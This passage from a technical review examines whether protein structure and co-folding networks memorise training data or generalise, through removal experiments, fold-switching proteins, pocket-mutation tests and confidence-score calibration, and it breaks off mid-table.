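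The training used 20,167 structures, which by Apheris's estimate roughly tripled the amount of drug-related data. The test used another 1,056 from the same five companies. According to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, which summarised the Nature report, none of these were used in training. The test's measures were close to those in Runs N' Poses, with thresholds of 2 Å for the ligand's RMSD and 0.8 for an lDDT of the protein–ligand distances.

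The Russian business outlet Inc. reported that the new model made highly accurate predictions for more than half of the test structures, compared with about a third for the original OpenFold3 and about 40% for Boltz-2. Apheris says the new model leads the best public model by 10 points for the pose and 11 for the protein–ligand distances.

The public models cannot have trained on the companies' structures, and their success rates are far below the 75% or more that AlphaFold3 reaches on PoseBusters. The networks and the criteria are not identical, but Runs N' Poses would lead one to expect a drop of this size if company complexes have fewer precedents in the PDB.

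It is harder to tell whether the new model copes better with unfamiliar complexes. A company often solves dozens of structures of one protein bound to slight variants of one molecule. If these are split between the training and test sets, the test complexes will have near-copies in the training data. Apheris reports no results by similarity, so the gain could come from additional familiar cases, as with Boltz-2. The joint model also outperformed versions trained on one company's data alone, so pooling the data helped. This could be because the network learned something general or because several companies work on the same proteins.

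Better predictions on their current projects are valuable to the companies in either case. Outsiders can do little to check these predictions, because the model is not freely available for independent tests and the work had not yet been peer reviewed when Inc. reported it.

Isomorphic, a drug-discovery company, has made a stronger claim for its closed system, IsoDDE. Mohammed AlQuraishi, whose laboratory worked with the companies on OpenFold3, told Scientific American that he was especially impressed by its predictions for molecules vastly different from its training data. If those predictions hold up, the weakness that Runs N' Poses found is not common to all networks. But the evidence comes from Isomorphic's own report, and the company does not plan to reveal how the system works.

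New public structures will make it easier to test the open models. The OpenBind consortium released 717 ligand-bound structures for this purpose in August 2026, along with its own co-folding model (Colbert 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*). Scoring each complex on the Runs N' Poses measure would show how many are unlike the training data.

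## Experiments that separate memorisation from generalisation

Co-folding models do best on ligand poses that resemble their training data, but this correlation doesn't show that missing training examples cause the failures. To test whether they do, researchers remove a class of examples from the training data, retrain the network from scratch, and test it on the removed class. If accuracy collapses on that class but holds everywhere else, the missing examples are the cause.

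A removal experiment keeps the test cases the same and changes only the training data, so it avoids the other differences between familiar and unfamiliar cases that complicate benchmarks. Removing examples makes the training set smaller, so a good experiment includes a control network that loses the same number of other examples. The removal also has to be thorough. Networks that imitate climate simulations may already have trained on the future scenarios meant to test them, because the training and test data come from the same pool of simulations. *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (2026) avoids this problem by training only on simulations of the years 1850 to 2014. A random split can put similarly extreme storms in both the training and test sets, so *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026)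 withholds the 96 most extreme storms as a group.

Retraining is expensive, so several of the studies below compare existing networks instead. Their evidence about causes is weaker.

### Retraining without a class of structures

Jumper and colleagues released AlphaFold2's weights but not its training code, so outsiders could not run removal experiments until the OpenFold project reproduced the training. On 90 domains from CASP15, *OpenProteinSet* reports a mean GDT_TS of 73.8 for OpenFold and 74.6 for AlphaFold2, a difference well within the margin of error.

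Ahdritz and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, retrained the network on deliberately small or one-sided sets of structures. In the most drastic runs, they removed nearly all examples of a class of secondary structure, such as helices or strands. They describe the network as remarkably robust at generalising even then.

A network that could only retrieve whole folds from memory should have failed on the missing class, so the result suggests that AlphaFold2's design can assemble folds it has not trained on. But a few examples of the missing elements remained in the training data for the network to learn from. It also had alignments, which can supply the contacts that hold a new fold together. The runs do not show what the network does when an alignment supports more than one shape.

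### Proteins with two folds

Fold-switching proteins are a natural test of that case. Part of such a protein's chain can take two shapes with different secondary structure, usually in response to a change in the cell. RfaH, a bacterial protein that helps control which genes the cell reads, has a domain made of helices. When RfaH binds to a particular DNA sequence and to the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, the domain refolds into a beta sheet. Lee and Porter (2026) estimate in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* that perhaps 4% to 5% of proteins switch folds.

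A network that had learned the physics of folding should find both shapes of a fold-switching protein. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, using over 280,000 predictions for 92 such proteins. Both shapes of all 92 were in OpenFold's training set, so they were probably in AlphaFold2's as well. The team counted a prediction method as successful on a protein only if it produced both shapes. They scored only the part of the chain that switches, because a score for the whole protein can hide an error there.

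| Method | Both shapes found (of 92) |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold2, standard | 11 |
| AlphaFold2, version for complexes | 12 |
| AlphaFold3, with binding partners where possible | 7 |
| SPEACH_AF, which masks columns of the alignment | 7 |
| AF-cluster, which splits the alignment into groups of similar sequences | 18 |
| All methods combined | 32 |

The combined success rate is 35%. Having both shapes in the training data was clearly not enough for AlphaFold to reproduce them. A lack of information in the alignments doesn't fully explain the failures either, because a separate statistical method had found coevolution specific to each of the two shapes in the alignments of 56 fold switchers, and AlphaFold2 missed a shape in 35 of these.

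Chakravarty and colleagues made about 280,000 predictions for seven proteins with at least one shape outside the training data. Five of the seven are distant relatives of RfaH. AlphaFold succeeded on only one protein, the relative whose switching domain is most similar to that of the familiar RfaH from *E. coli*. AF-cluster produced both shapes for four of the five relatives, but its helical models had very low confidence, and it also produced helical models for two relatives that do not switch.

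The drop from 35% to one in seven is based on very few proteins. If the true success rate on the seven were also 35%, one success or none would still occur about 24% of the time. Five of the seven belong to the same family, so they are not independent tests. One of the other two, BCCIPα, may not switch folds.

BCCIPα better illustrates a different error. This human protein is about 80% identical in sequence to another form, BCCIPβ, but its measured shape is completely different. AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3 both predict the BCCIPβ shape for it. Laboratories have only measured BCCIPα attached to a partner protein, so it might adopt the BCCIPβ shape when alone. However, adding the partner to the input did not change the prediction.

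*Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (Chakravarty, Lee and Porter, 2024) describes three similar cases. One is the precursor of interleukin-18, an immune protein, which has 36 more residues than the mature form and a different shape. AlphaFold3's model of the precursor is within 1 Å of the mature form, which was probably in the training data, but more than 12 Å from the precursor's experimental structure. The networks seem to have made the same kind of mistake with the shortened myoglobin.

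### Predictions that contradict the alignment

Comparing AlphaFold2's passes on RfaH helps show where its prediction comes from. On the first pass, the pair table depends only on the alignment, because recycling has not yet added the predicted structure. Chakravarty and colleagues ran RfaH through ColabFold and looked at the output of each pass. The first pass predicted the beta sheet, as the coevolution in the alignment suggests. Over the next passes, the predicted domain changed to helices.

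ColabFold draws a new sample of sequences from the alignment for every pass, so the later samples might have favoured helices. To check, the team ran each sample through the network separately, for a single pass. Every sample produced the sheet. The helical shape must therefore have come from somewhere other than the alignment, and the team's explanation is that AlphaFold2 had memorised it from the PDB.

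A second test supported this. The network received only the sequence of the switching domain, with no alignment, and made one pass. All 25 predicted structures were helical. In the laboratory, the isolated domain forms a sheet, so the network reproduced a structure from the PDB instead of the one the domain forms on its own.

The helical prediction in this second test does not prove that the network memorised the structure. Lee and Porter report that a network called CFold also predicts helices from that single sequence, although its training data did not include the helical form of RfaH. A network may predict helices from the sequence simply because it has learned which short stretches tend to form them.

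The full alignment gives a better comparison. Chakravarty, Lee and Porter show that, with this alignment and the same amount of sampling, AlphaFold2 confidently predicts the helical form of RfaH and CFold confidently predicts the sheet form. The networks share a design, but only AlphaFold2 had the helical structure in its training data. The comparison is close to an experiment that removes one protein's structure from the training data, though the two training sets also differ in many other structures.

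Another case is XCL1, a human immune protein that exists both as a single chain and as a pair of chains with a different fold. When asked for the pair, AlphaFold3 took contacts from the alignment that belong within the single chain and placed some of them between the two chains. The resulting model is more than 16 Å from the experimental structure. AlphaFold2 predicts the pair correctly from the sequence alone, which Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues attribute to memorisation. If they are right, memorisation can also help a network avoid structures that fit the contacts but do not exist.

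### CFold, trained on one shape per protein

CFold comes closest to a removal experiment for proteins with several shapes. To make CFold, Bryant and Noé retrained AlphaFold2's architecture on a version of the PDB with alternative shapes removed, and without templates. According to Lee and Porter, it predicted 57% of the alternative shapes correctly. It could not have memorised those shapes, so this is good evidence that the architecture can generalise to structures outside its training data.

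Most of the successes involved small or moderate changes, such as two domains swinging apart or a loop moving. CFold had trouble with large changes. In *AlphaFold2’s training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2024) tested CFold on eight fold-switching proteins from six families. Lee and Porter describe CFold's failure on such proteins as systematic.

CFold found 57% of shapes it had never trained on, while AlphaFold found both shapes for only 35% of proteins whose shapes it had probably trained on, but the two figures describe different proteins. When two domains swing apart, most pairs of touching residues stay the same, so nearly the same pair table fits both shapes, and random variation between runs can be enough to produce one or the other. When a helix becomes a strand, as in fold switchers, many of the contacts change, so the network needs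 a substantially different table. Together, the results show that the network can rearrange familiar parts of a protein but rarely finds a second set of contacts.

Researchers disagree about what the alignment contributes when AlphaFold2 does predict a second fold. Wayment-Steele and colleagues, who developed AF-cluster, argue that AlphaFold2 detects coevolution in small groups of related sequences. In 12 of 345 groups, AlphaFold2 predicted the expected shape of RfaH or of Mad2, another fold switcher, at least half the time. When they shuffled the columns of the alignments, which should destroy coevolution, AlphaFold2 succeeded less often.

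Lee and Porter gave the same 12 groups to CFold and generated 1,200 structures, none of which agreed with experiment. Lee and Porter conclude that AlphaFold2 must have trained on an alternative fold to predict it from such a group.

Both findings could be right. The sequences in a group may help AlphaFold2 select a fold that it already stores, in which case it would need both the alignment and the training structure. Alternatively, CFold may be worse at using small alignments because it had fewer structures to learn from. A stronger test would be to train two networks on equally large sets, one with the alternative folds and one without. Much of the evidence for memorisation in fold switchers comes from Porter's laboratory, so independent replication would be valuable.

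### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting has a removal experiment with the controls that the protein studies lack. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained only on weaker tropical cyclones can forecast the strongest ones. The network was FourCastNet, which predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead and then uses each prediction as input for the next. Its training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and covered 1979 to 2015.

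Cyclones are stronger when the air pressure at their centre is lower. Sun and colleagues removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly the level of a Category 3 storm. This removed a quarter of the data. They made a control set by removing a quarter at random while keeping all the strong storms, and two further sets by removing strong storms from one ocean only. They trained five networks on each set, with different random starting weights, to check that the results did not depend on those weights.

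The test was on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, which counts as Category 5 in ERA5.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong storms kept | About the same |
| Strong storms removed everywhere | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms removed from one ocean | Storms there intensify, many to well below 970 hPa, but forecasts are less accurate than with all the data |

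The control network did as well as the one trained on everything, so the smaller amount of data cannot explain the failure. The network trained without strong storms could not predict pressures far beyond those in its training data. When Sun and colleagues started a forecast from a storm stronger than any in that data, the network predicted that the storm would weaken. A few of its forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

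This network had trained on equally low pressures outside the tropics, but those examples did not help it forecast strong tropical storms, because storms at higher latitudes get their energy in a different way and their low pressure is much less closely linked to strong wind. Training on strong tropical storms in another ocean did help, because they work in the same way as the storms the network had to forecast. For this network, an event was outside the training data if nothing in that data behaved like it, even when the event's individual values were within the training range.

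Ordinary tests would have missed the failure. All the networks were about equally accurate on global weather, and the one trained without strong storms predicted the paths of Category 5 storms about as well as the one trained on the full dataset. Averages over CASP targets or recent PDB entries could hide similar failures.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts satisfy a basic physical relation between a storm's winds and the pressure differences that drive them. Near the storm's centre, forecasts from both the full network and the network trained without strong storms failed this test. The full network therefore forecast strong storms fairly well without having learned this piece of physics. Accurate protein predictions likewise do not prove that a network has learned the physics of folding.

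Sun and colleagues tested only one network, because training each copy took about a week on four high-end processors. They expect the result to apply to other weather networks that learn in a similar way.

Newer networks forecast some aspects of cyclones better. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared three of them with the physics-based forecasts of the European weather centre, ECMWF, on 178 storms. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, one network, FGN, assigned more probability than ECMWF did to the places where the storm went. But FGN still underestimated the strongest winds, which ECMWF forecast more accurately. Chalumeau and colleagues removed no storms from the training data, so their study does not test whether the newer networks can extrapolate to stronger storms.

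### Alloys that a network has and has not trained on

Some networks in materials science lose only a little accuracy on new examples. Machine-learned interatomic potentials are networks that predict a material's energy from the positions of its atoms. They are trained on calculations from density-functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method, and run much faster than DFT.

Hart and Pursley (2026), in *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, tested fourteen of these networks, without retraining them, on about 1.45 million structures from a DFT database that none of the networks had trained on. Nearly all the structures were alloys. For each network, they split the alloys by whether the same crystal structure appears in its training data, and compared the errors on the two groups.

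Eight of the networks had trained mainly on OMat24, a collection of 118 million structures. Their average errors were 16 to 29 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom on familiar alloys and 5 to 12 meV higher on new ones. This increase is modest, given that independent DFT databases differ from one another by 16 to 30 meV on average for the same crystals. For five networks trained on smaller collections, the increase was 33 to 78 meV.

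Part of the increase occurs because new alloys tend to be less stable than familiar ones, and all the networks do worse on unstable alloys. After Hart and Pursley matched the two groups on stability and number of elements, the increase was 4 to 11 meV for the OMat24 networks and 10 to 43 meV for the other five.

Memorisation does not explain the difference between these groups of networks. The OMat24 networks also had the lowest errors on alloys that were new to them, where their advantage should have disappeared if it came only from having trained on more of the test alloys.

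Hart and Pursley also tested for memorisation directly, using compounds that appear in only one of the training databases, Alexandria. Networks trained on these compounds did no better on them, relative to other compounds, than networks that had not seen them, and any advantage was below 1 meV per atom. In the same test with compounds from a smaller database, the Materials Project, networks trained only on that database had an advantage of 5 to 15 meV. The test can therefore detect an effect of this kind, and the networks that showed it had trained on less data.

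Most of the new alloys differ little from the training data, which usually contains the same chemical composition with a different arrangement of atoms. Hart and Pursley think a test truly outside the training distribution is "nearly impossible to construct" with databases this large. Their result provides little evidence of how the networks would perform on an element or a type of bonding they have never trained on.

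### New combinations and values beyond the known range

The successes in these experiments mostly involved new combinations of known parts. OpenFold predicted folds from a class of structure it had hardly trained on, CFold moved familiar domains into new positions, and the best alloy networks handled new arrangements of familiar elements. FourCastNet could apply what it had learned about storms in one ocean to another, but could not forecast storms stronger than any it had trained on.

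An ocean study suggests that new combinations can be difficult too. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tested a network that imitates an ocean simulation on the climate of 6,000 years ago. It used that period because the surface wind and heat had different patterns from the training data but similar values. The network reproduced the large-scale patterns and the seasons but had difficulty with interactions deep in the ocean. Further training improved its scores on the usual measures but did not reliably improve its results on this test.

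Fold switchers do not fit neatly into either category. Their sequences are ordinary and their helices and strands are common in the PDB, so the second fold is in one sense a new combination of known parts. But the network has to predict a different set of contacts for a sequence it already associates with another fold. Success therefore depends both on whether the parts are familiar and on whether the alignment, or something else in the input, leads the network to the new combination.

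OpenFold and CFold had alignments to work from, so their successes show that a network can predict an unfamiliar structure when related sequences provide information about it. Orphan proteins have no related sequences, and the main gap in the evidence about them is whether a network can do this without them. A direct test would be to remove a protein family's structures from the PDB data and its sequences from the language model's data, retrain, and predict the structure of a family member from its sequence alone.

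## Tests that alter the input

Retraining a network to see what it has memorised takes a lot of time and computation. Researchers need much less of both to alter the existing network's input so that, according to physics, the answer should change. For example, if positively charged residues hold a negatively charged ligand in place, a researcher can replace those residues in the sequence and run the prediction again. The network should then move the ligand if it has learned why the ligand binds, but will probably leave it in place if it has only learned where such ligands usually sit.

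The test needs no new experimental structure, but usually nobody has measured what the altered protein does, so the researcher has to justify the expected answer in some other way.

### Replacing the residues around ATP

*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested AlphaFold3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom. Its main example was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP has a tail of three negatively charged phosphate groups, and positively charged residues in the enzyme's binding pocket hold this tail in place.

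They found 11 residues with side chains within 3.5 Å of the ATP and replaced all of them at once, in three ways. Glycine has almost no side chain, so changing every residue to glycine removes the contacts and leaves a hole. Phenylalanine has a bulky, water-repelling ring, and 11 of them should fill the pocket. For the third alteration, they gave each residue a substitute with very different properties, using the Miyata distance:

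d = √((Δp/σₚ)² + (Δv/σᵥ)²)

Here Δp and Δv are the differences in polarity and volume between two amino acids, and each σ is the standard deviation of those differences. Lysine, a large charged amino acid, became glycine (d = 3.54), and aspartate, a small charged one, became the large tryptophan (d = 4.88).

To check that ATP should leave the altered pockets, the team simulated the atoms' movement with funnel metadynamics, which drives ATP in and out of the pocket many times and estimates how likely it is to be bound.

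| CDK2 pocket | Simulated probability that ATP is bound | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 61% | All four models find the pose, with an RMSD from 0.2 Å (AlphaFold3) to 2.2 Å (RoseTTAFold All-Atom) |
| All glycine | 42% | All four keep essentially the same pose |
| All phenylalanine | 0% | Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom keep ATP entirely in the pocket; all four still favour that site |
| Dissimilar residues | 0% | ATP stays in the original site with little change of pose |

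Several predictions for the phenylalanine and dissimilar pockets contain overlapping atoms. The models did respond a little to the new chemistry. For instance, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 stacked one of ATP's rings against a newly introduced tryptophan, which is a favourable contact.

The glycine test is the weakest of the three. ATP can still touch the protein's backbone in the altered pocket, and its simulated probability of being bound is only 19 percentage points lower than in the real pocket. A prediction that keeps ATP in place is therefore not clearly wrong.

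All four models had trained on CDK2 with ATP, so the team repeated the test on a structure that none of them had trained on, an inhibitor bound to another enzyme, MEK1. AlphaFold3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 kept nearly the same pose through all three alterations. RoseTTAFold All-Atom got the pose wrong even for the unaltered protein. The complex has a similarity of 46 to the training data on the Runs N' Poses measure, which Masters and colleagues consider low. But even complexes that score 30 to 40 usually have a close relative of the protein in the training data, with nearly the same pocket. The test therefore shows that a model can keep a pose despite changes to the pocket without having trained on that exact complex, but it provides little evidence about new kinds of pocket.

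After a reviewer objected that the first version of their paper was little more than two case studies, Masters and colleagues altered the pockets of 285 complexes from a standard docking benchmark, CASF-2016, and ran AlphaFold3 on them. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, the share within 2 Å of the experimental pose fell from 78% for the unaltered proteins to between 42% and 52% for the altered ones, depending on the type of alteration. Between a third and almost half of the correct poses were therefore lost. This suggests that AlphaFold3 does respond to changes in the pocket, but less than physics would suggest. Masters and colleagues could not explain which poses stayed correct by protein family, properties of the pocket and ligand, or the number of similar training examples.

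### Changing the ligand instead

The team also changed the ligand while keeping the protein the same. Glucose binds to the enzyme glucose dehydrogenase mainly through hydrogen bonds from its alcohol groups. Attaching methyl groups to the alcohol groups removes these bonds one by one and makes the molecule bulkier. In the simulations, the probability of binding is 91% for ordinary glucose, 81% with one methyl group, 6% with two and zero with three or more.

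AlphaFold3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom gradually moved the ligand out as more methyl groups were added, though it stayed near the pocket. Boltz-1 left even the fully methylated molecule close to the original site. Chai-1 expelled the ligand after a single methyl group. Masters and colleagues describe this as the expected response, but their own simulation suggests that a molecule with one methyl group should still be bound most of the time. Moving the ligand therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned the physics.

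Another series of tests replaced ATP's negative tail with one carrying one, two or three positive charges. The pocket is positively charged and should repel such a tail, and in the simulations none of these molecules stayed bound. The first positive charge barely changed the models' predictions. With three charges, AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1 moved the molecule partly out of the pocket, while Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom hardly moved it.

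### No way to answer "does not bind"

In the *Peer Review File* published by Nature Communications, one reviewer pointed out that these models were designed for proteins and ligands already known to interact, so it is "perhaps unsurprising" that they fail to recognise pairs that don't interact. Because the output always includes both molecules, the user is in effect asking where the ligand would sit if it bound, and the original pocket may be the best answer even when the ligand would not bind.

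This defence works well for the glycine predictions but poorly for the overlapping atoms in the other two pockets, because two atoms cannot occupy the same space whatever the models were asked to predict. As Masters and colleagues note, co-folding models can place a ligand anywhere on the protein's surface, so the models could have avoided the overlaps by moving ATP elsewhere. They also moved some of the altered ligands, so the output format does not force them to keep a ligand in its pocket.

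Many of the retained poses have no overlaps, including all those with a positively charged tail. The objection is harder to dismiss for these poses. The simulation confines the ligand to a funnel-shaped region around the pocket, so it compares being in the pocket with being just outside it. It does not show whether the ligand would bind better elsewhere on the surface. Masters and colleagues think better sites are likely, but to show this they would need to compare the energies of poses across the whole surface.

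A neat pose in a pocket can still mislead a drug designer who does not know whether the molecule binds, because it looks like evidence that it does. The confidence scores may offer some warning. According to *Bias in the AlphaFold3 prediction of ligand induced domain motion* (2026), AlphaFold3 predicts much the same movement in an enzyme for molecules that do not bind as for its natural ligand, but it gives those molecules a lower pLDDT. In the CASF test, however, the share of poses that survived depended little on confidence.

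A fairer test would check whether a model's outputs distinguish real pairs from false ones, without requiring the model to reject any pair outright. *Structural plausibility without binding specificity* makes this comparison for AlphaFold3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1, using 106 real antibody–antigen pairs and 11,342 shuffled ones. In *Overconfident*, the biotechnology company A-Alpha Bio makes a related comparison using over seven million of its own binding measurements. It reports that confidence scores filter out many non-binders but do especially badly on the effects of single mutations.

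### Other objections from the reviewers

Another reviewer argued that the result was already known. When a few residues change, a database search still finds the same homologs, so a model that relies on the alignment receives almost the same information as before. Masters and colleagues agree that this probably explains much of the behaviour. They reply that an alignment contains no coevolutionary signal between a protein and a drug-like ligand, and that Chai-1, which they say does not use alignments, has the same fault. But an alignment can identify the protein as a close relative of many ATP-binding enzymes in the training data, and that may be enough for a model to put ATP in the usual place.

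Models may also differ in how much they rely on their input. *bish-bash-fold*, a study presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, separated the internal activity of AlphaFold3 and Boltz-2 into features, then degraded the alignment or sequence and observed which features changed. AlphaFold3 was less sensitive to these changes than Boltz-2. Some of the features seem to reflect what a model has learned about proteins in general rather than anything in the input.

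The same reviewer asked for experimental evidence that the alterations prevent binding. Masters and colleagues have none, and concede a small possibility that some of the predicted poses are right. The reviewer also asked whether the altered proteins would still fold, so the team ran AlphaFold3 on the altered CASF proteins without their ligands. In 95% of cases, the predicted backbone stayed within 1.5 Å of the original structure. This check is circular, because a model that underestimates the effect of mutations on binding may well underestimate their effect on folding too.

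The simulations are therefore the main evidence that the ligands should leave. They have limits too, since they give even the unaltered CDK2 complex only a 61% probability of being bound. Physical methods that need less computation did much worse. In the replies to the reviewers, a standard energy estimate rated ATP as more tightly bound in the phenylalanine-filled pocket than in the real one. A docking program that could search the whole protein put ATP back into that pocket, within 2.3 Å of its usual position. The program used a predicted structure that already had room for the ligand, which helps explain the result, but some physics-based methods evidently fail this kind of test as well.

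### Charged residues inside a protein

A laboratory error led to a measurement of an altered protein, which the binding tests lacked. *Do AI Models for Protein Structure Prediction Get Electrostatics Right?* describes a variant of U1A, a small RNA-binding protein, that Makhatadze's laboratory made because of a miscommunication. Four of its residues had been replaced with ionizable ones, whose side chains can gain or lose a proton and so become charged. Charged groups are much more stable in water than among the water-repelling residues of a protein's core, so they normally lie on the surface.

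Measurements showed that the variant has at least twice as much helix as ordinary U1A. It also forms groups of three, whereas ordinary U1A stays single. AlphaFold2, RoseTTAFold2, OmegaFold and ESMFold all predicted that the variant would match the ordinary structure to within 1 Å, with two of the new ionizable residues completely buried in the core.

Makhatadze then generated thousands of U1A sequences with ionizable residues in some or all of the 12 core positions. Depending on the model, most of the predicted structures kept the U1A fold with ionizable residues fully buried, which he judged physically implausible. The same often happened with two proteins of similar size, acylphosphatase and the designed protein TOP7. In 50-nanosecond simulations started from some of the predictions, the structures quickly shifted to expose the buried residues.

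The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published what appears to be the final version, *The accuracy of electrostatic interactions captured by AI protein structure prediction models*, in July 2026. Makhatadze's university, RPI (2026), says in a statement about the paper that OmegaFold and ESMFold produced fewer impossible structures than AlphaFold2 and RoseTTAFold2, but that all four did poorly with ionizable residues and overestimated their own accuracy.

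The evidence is strongest for the original variant, because the measured amount of helix contradicts all four predictions, but there is no experimental structure to compare them with. The three chains may also stabilise each other in a shape that one chain would not adopt alone, and a single-chain prediction would then be unlikely to show that shape.

For the thousands of other sequences, the argument depends on how firm the rule about buried charges is, and the rule has exceptions. Many enzymes have ionizable groups in their interiors, usually uncharged, and biochemists have made 25 variants of one unusually stable bacterial enzyme, each with a lysine inside it. Such changes generally make a protein less stable but do not always unfold it. A single buried ionizable residue is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is wrong, but a core made up largely of them is very strong evidence. The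 simulations are weaker evidence than they seem, because standard simulations fix each residue's charge at the start. If the buried residues started out charged, the simulation would push them outwards even where a real protein would keep them inside, uncharged.

### Small changes that should not matter

An earlier paper, *On the Robustness of AlphaFold* (Alkhouri, Jha and colleagues, 2023), started from the opposite assumption, that a small change to a sequence should leave the structure unchanged. It changed up to five residues in each of 111 human and viral proteins linked to COVID-19. The substitutions were mild according to BLOSUM62, a table that scores how readily evolution exchanges one amino acid for another. The difference for each substitution is the score for keeping the original amino acid minus the score for the new one. Replacing leucine with the similar isoleucine gives a difference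 of 4 − 2 = 2, and the differences for each protein could total at most 20.

For each protein, Alkhouri and colleagues ran AlphaFold2 on 20 random variants and kept the one whose predicted structure differed most from the prediction for the original sequence. The average RMSD between the two predictions was 14.8 Å, and the average GDT_TS was around 35. They concluded that AlphaFold2 is not robust.

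This seems to contradict the finding that much larger changes barely affect networks' predictions. Part of the explanation is that the study picked the worst of 20 variants. For one 313-residue protein, the RMSD averaged 9.2 Å over all 20, compared with 14.4 Å for the worst. Many of the proteins are also long and have loose regions, which can inflate the RMSD by themselves. In a smaller test on six proteins, the one with the highest average pLDDT (94) shifted by 7 Å, while the others shifted by 11 to 27 Å. The main results include no repeat runs on unaltered sequences, which would have shown how much the predictions vary without any alteration. The study also compares predictions only with each other, so it cannot show which, if any, was right.

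The preprint *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* tested AlphaFold3 on 200 proteins. The predicted structures stayed the same when up to 40% of the residues were changed, even with substitutions chosen to destabilise the protein, and when 10% of the residues were missing. ESMFold's predictions changed more, but it is not known whether its structures for the altered proteins are correct.

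Natural homologs that differ at 40% of their positions usually share a fold, which may be why a network learns to ignore such differences. But evolution has eliminated most combinations of substitutions that prevent folding, so the similarity of the surviving homologs does not guarantee that a protein will tolerate substitutions that have not occurred in any lineage.

Alkhouri and colleagues acknowledge that a small change does not always preserve the structure, even in proteins that fold. The U1A variant is one exception, since only four substitutions changed both its helix content and the number of chains that join together. Some of the preprint's 200 proteins also have mutations that switch the fold in experiments, and AlphaFold3 usually failed to predict the switch. A network whose predictions never changed with mutations would get a perfect robustness score from Alkhouri and colleagues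 but would be wrong about U1A. Whether a prediction changes is therefore not reliable evidence of its accuracy without a measurement of the altered protein.

AlphaFold2 does respond to some mutations, predicting slight deformations around single substitutions. On average the size of these deformations is about right, though individual predictions can be unreliable. McBride and Tlusty (2023), in *AI-predicted protein deformation encodes energy landscape perturbation*, used them to examine how much physics the network captures. A network may thus have learned how a fold adjusts to a mutation without having learned which mutations destroy the fold.

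### Extreme inputs and ordinary ones

Researchers can find missing physics with little computation by altering the input. One reviewer estimated that the CASF experiment would need at most a couple of days on a gaming graphics card. Such tests show that a fault exists, but not how often it affects ordinary work, because users rarely submit an enzyme with 11 phenylalanines in its active site. The networks can fail badly on such a protein and still be accurate on most natural ones.

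Milder versions of these inputs are common, however. Biologists often want to know what a single mutation does to a patient's protein, and *DeltaDiff* (Cai, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes such mutants as a continuing challenge for structure predictors because their sequences are so similar to the original. Protein designers screen large numbers of artificial sequences that are further from natural ones. If their predictor predicts a folded structure despite a buried charge or a destabilised core, they may approve designs that do not fold.

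Mutations that make a virus or tumour resistant to a drug would provide a more realistic test. Laboratories have shown that some of them greatly weaken the drug's binding, so researchers would not have to rely on simulations for the expected answer. They could check whether a model moves the drug further, or lowers its confidence more, than it does for harmless mutations in the same pocket.

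## Confidence scores as warnings of failure

A wrong structure does less harm if it comes with a low confidence score, because the user then knows to run an experiment or leave the protein out of an analysis. Most users use pLDDT for this warning. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* summarises the usual interpretation, in which a score above 70 means that the backbone is correct and a score above 90 means that the side chains are correct as well.

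### How training produces the score

AlphaFold2 holds a list of 384 numbers for each residue, and a small part of the network, the confidence head, turns these numbers into a pLDDT. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* describes how training adjusts the head to make its pLDDT match the true lDDT of models of proteins with known crystal structures. For a new protein, the same head computes pLDDT with no crystal structure to check against.

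Wang and colleagues trained SimpleFold's folding network before its confidence module. They froze the folding network's weights, used it to generate structures, and sorted the true lDDT of each residue into one of 50 bins. The confidence module, which has four layers, assigns a probability to every bin. Its training minimises −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct bin.

The training procedure does not prevent high scores on proteins unlike the training examples, because those scores add nothing to the training error. The head's only information about a protein is the numbers it receives. An orphan will therefore score low if its numbers resemble those of badly predicted training proteins, but if the shortened myoglobin produces nearly the same numbers as full-length myoglobin, its score will be high.

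pLDDT also covers only local accuracy. For the arrangement of distant parts, AlphaFold predicts an error for every pair of residues, the predicted aligned error (PAE). This is the expected error in the position of residue j when the model and the true structure are aligned on residue i. A summary score for complexes, ipTM, converts these errors in the same way as TM-score does. For each residue i, it averages 1/(1 + (PAE/d₀)²) over all residues in the other chains, and then takes the highest of these averages. A high ipTM therefore means that the network predicts small errors in how the chains fit together.

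### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches the observed rate of being right. For example, about 80% of predictions given an 80% chance of being correct should be correct. Ranking ability is a separate property, which a score has if correct predictions tend to score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking ability is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so a score with no ranking ability has an AUC of 50%.

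Here are two invented scores for the same six predictions:

| Prediction | Correct? | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 99% | 50% |
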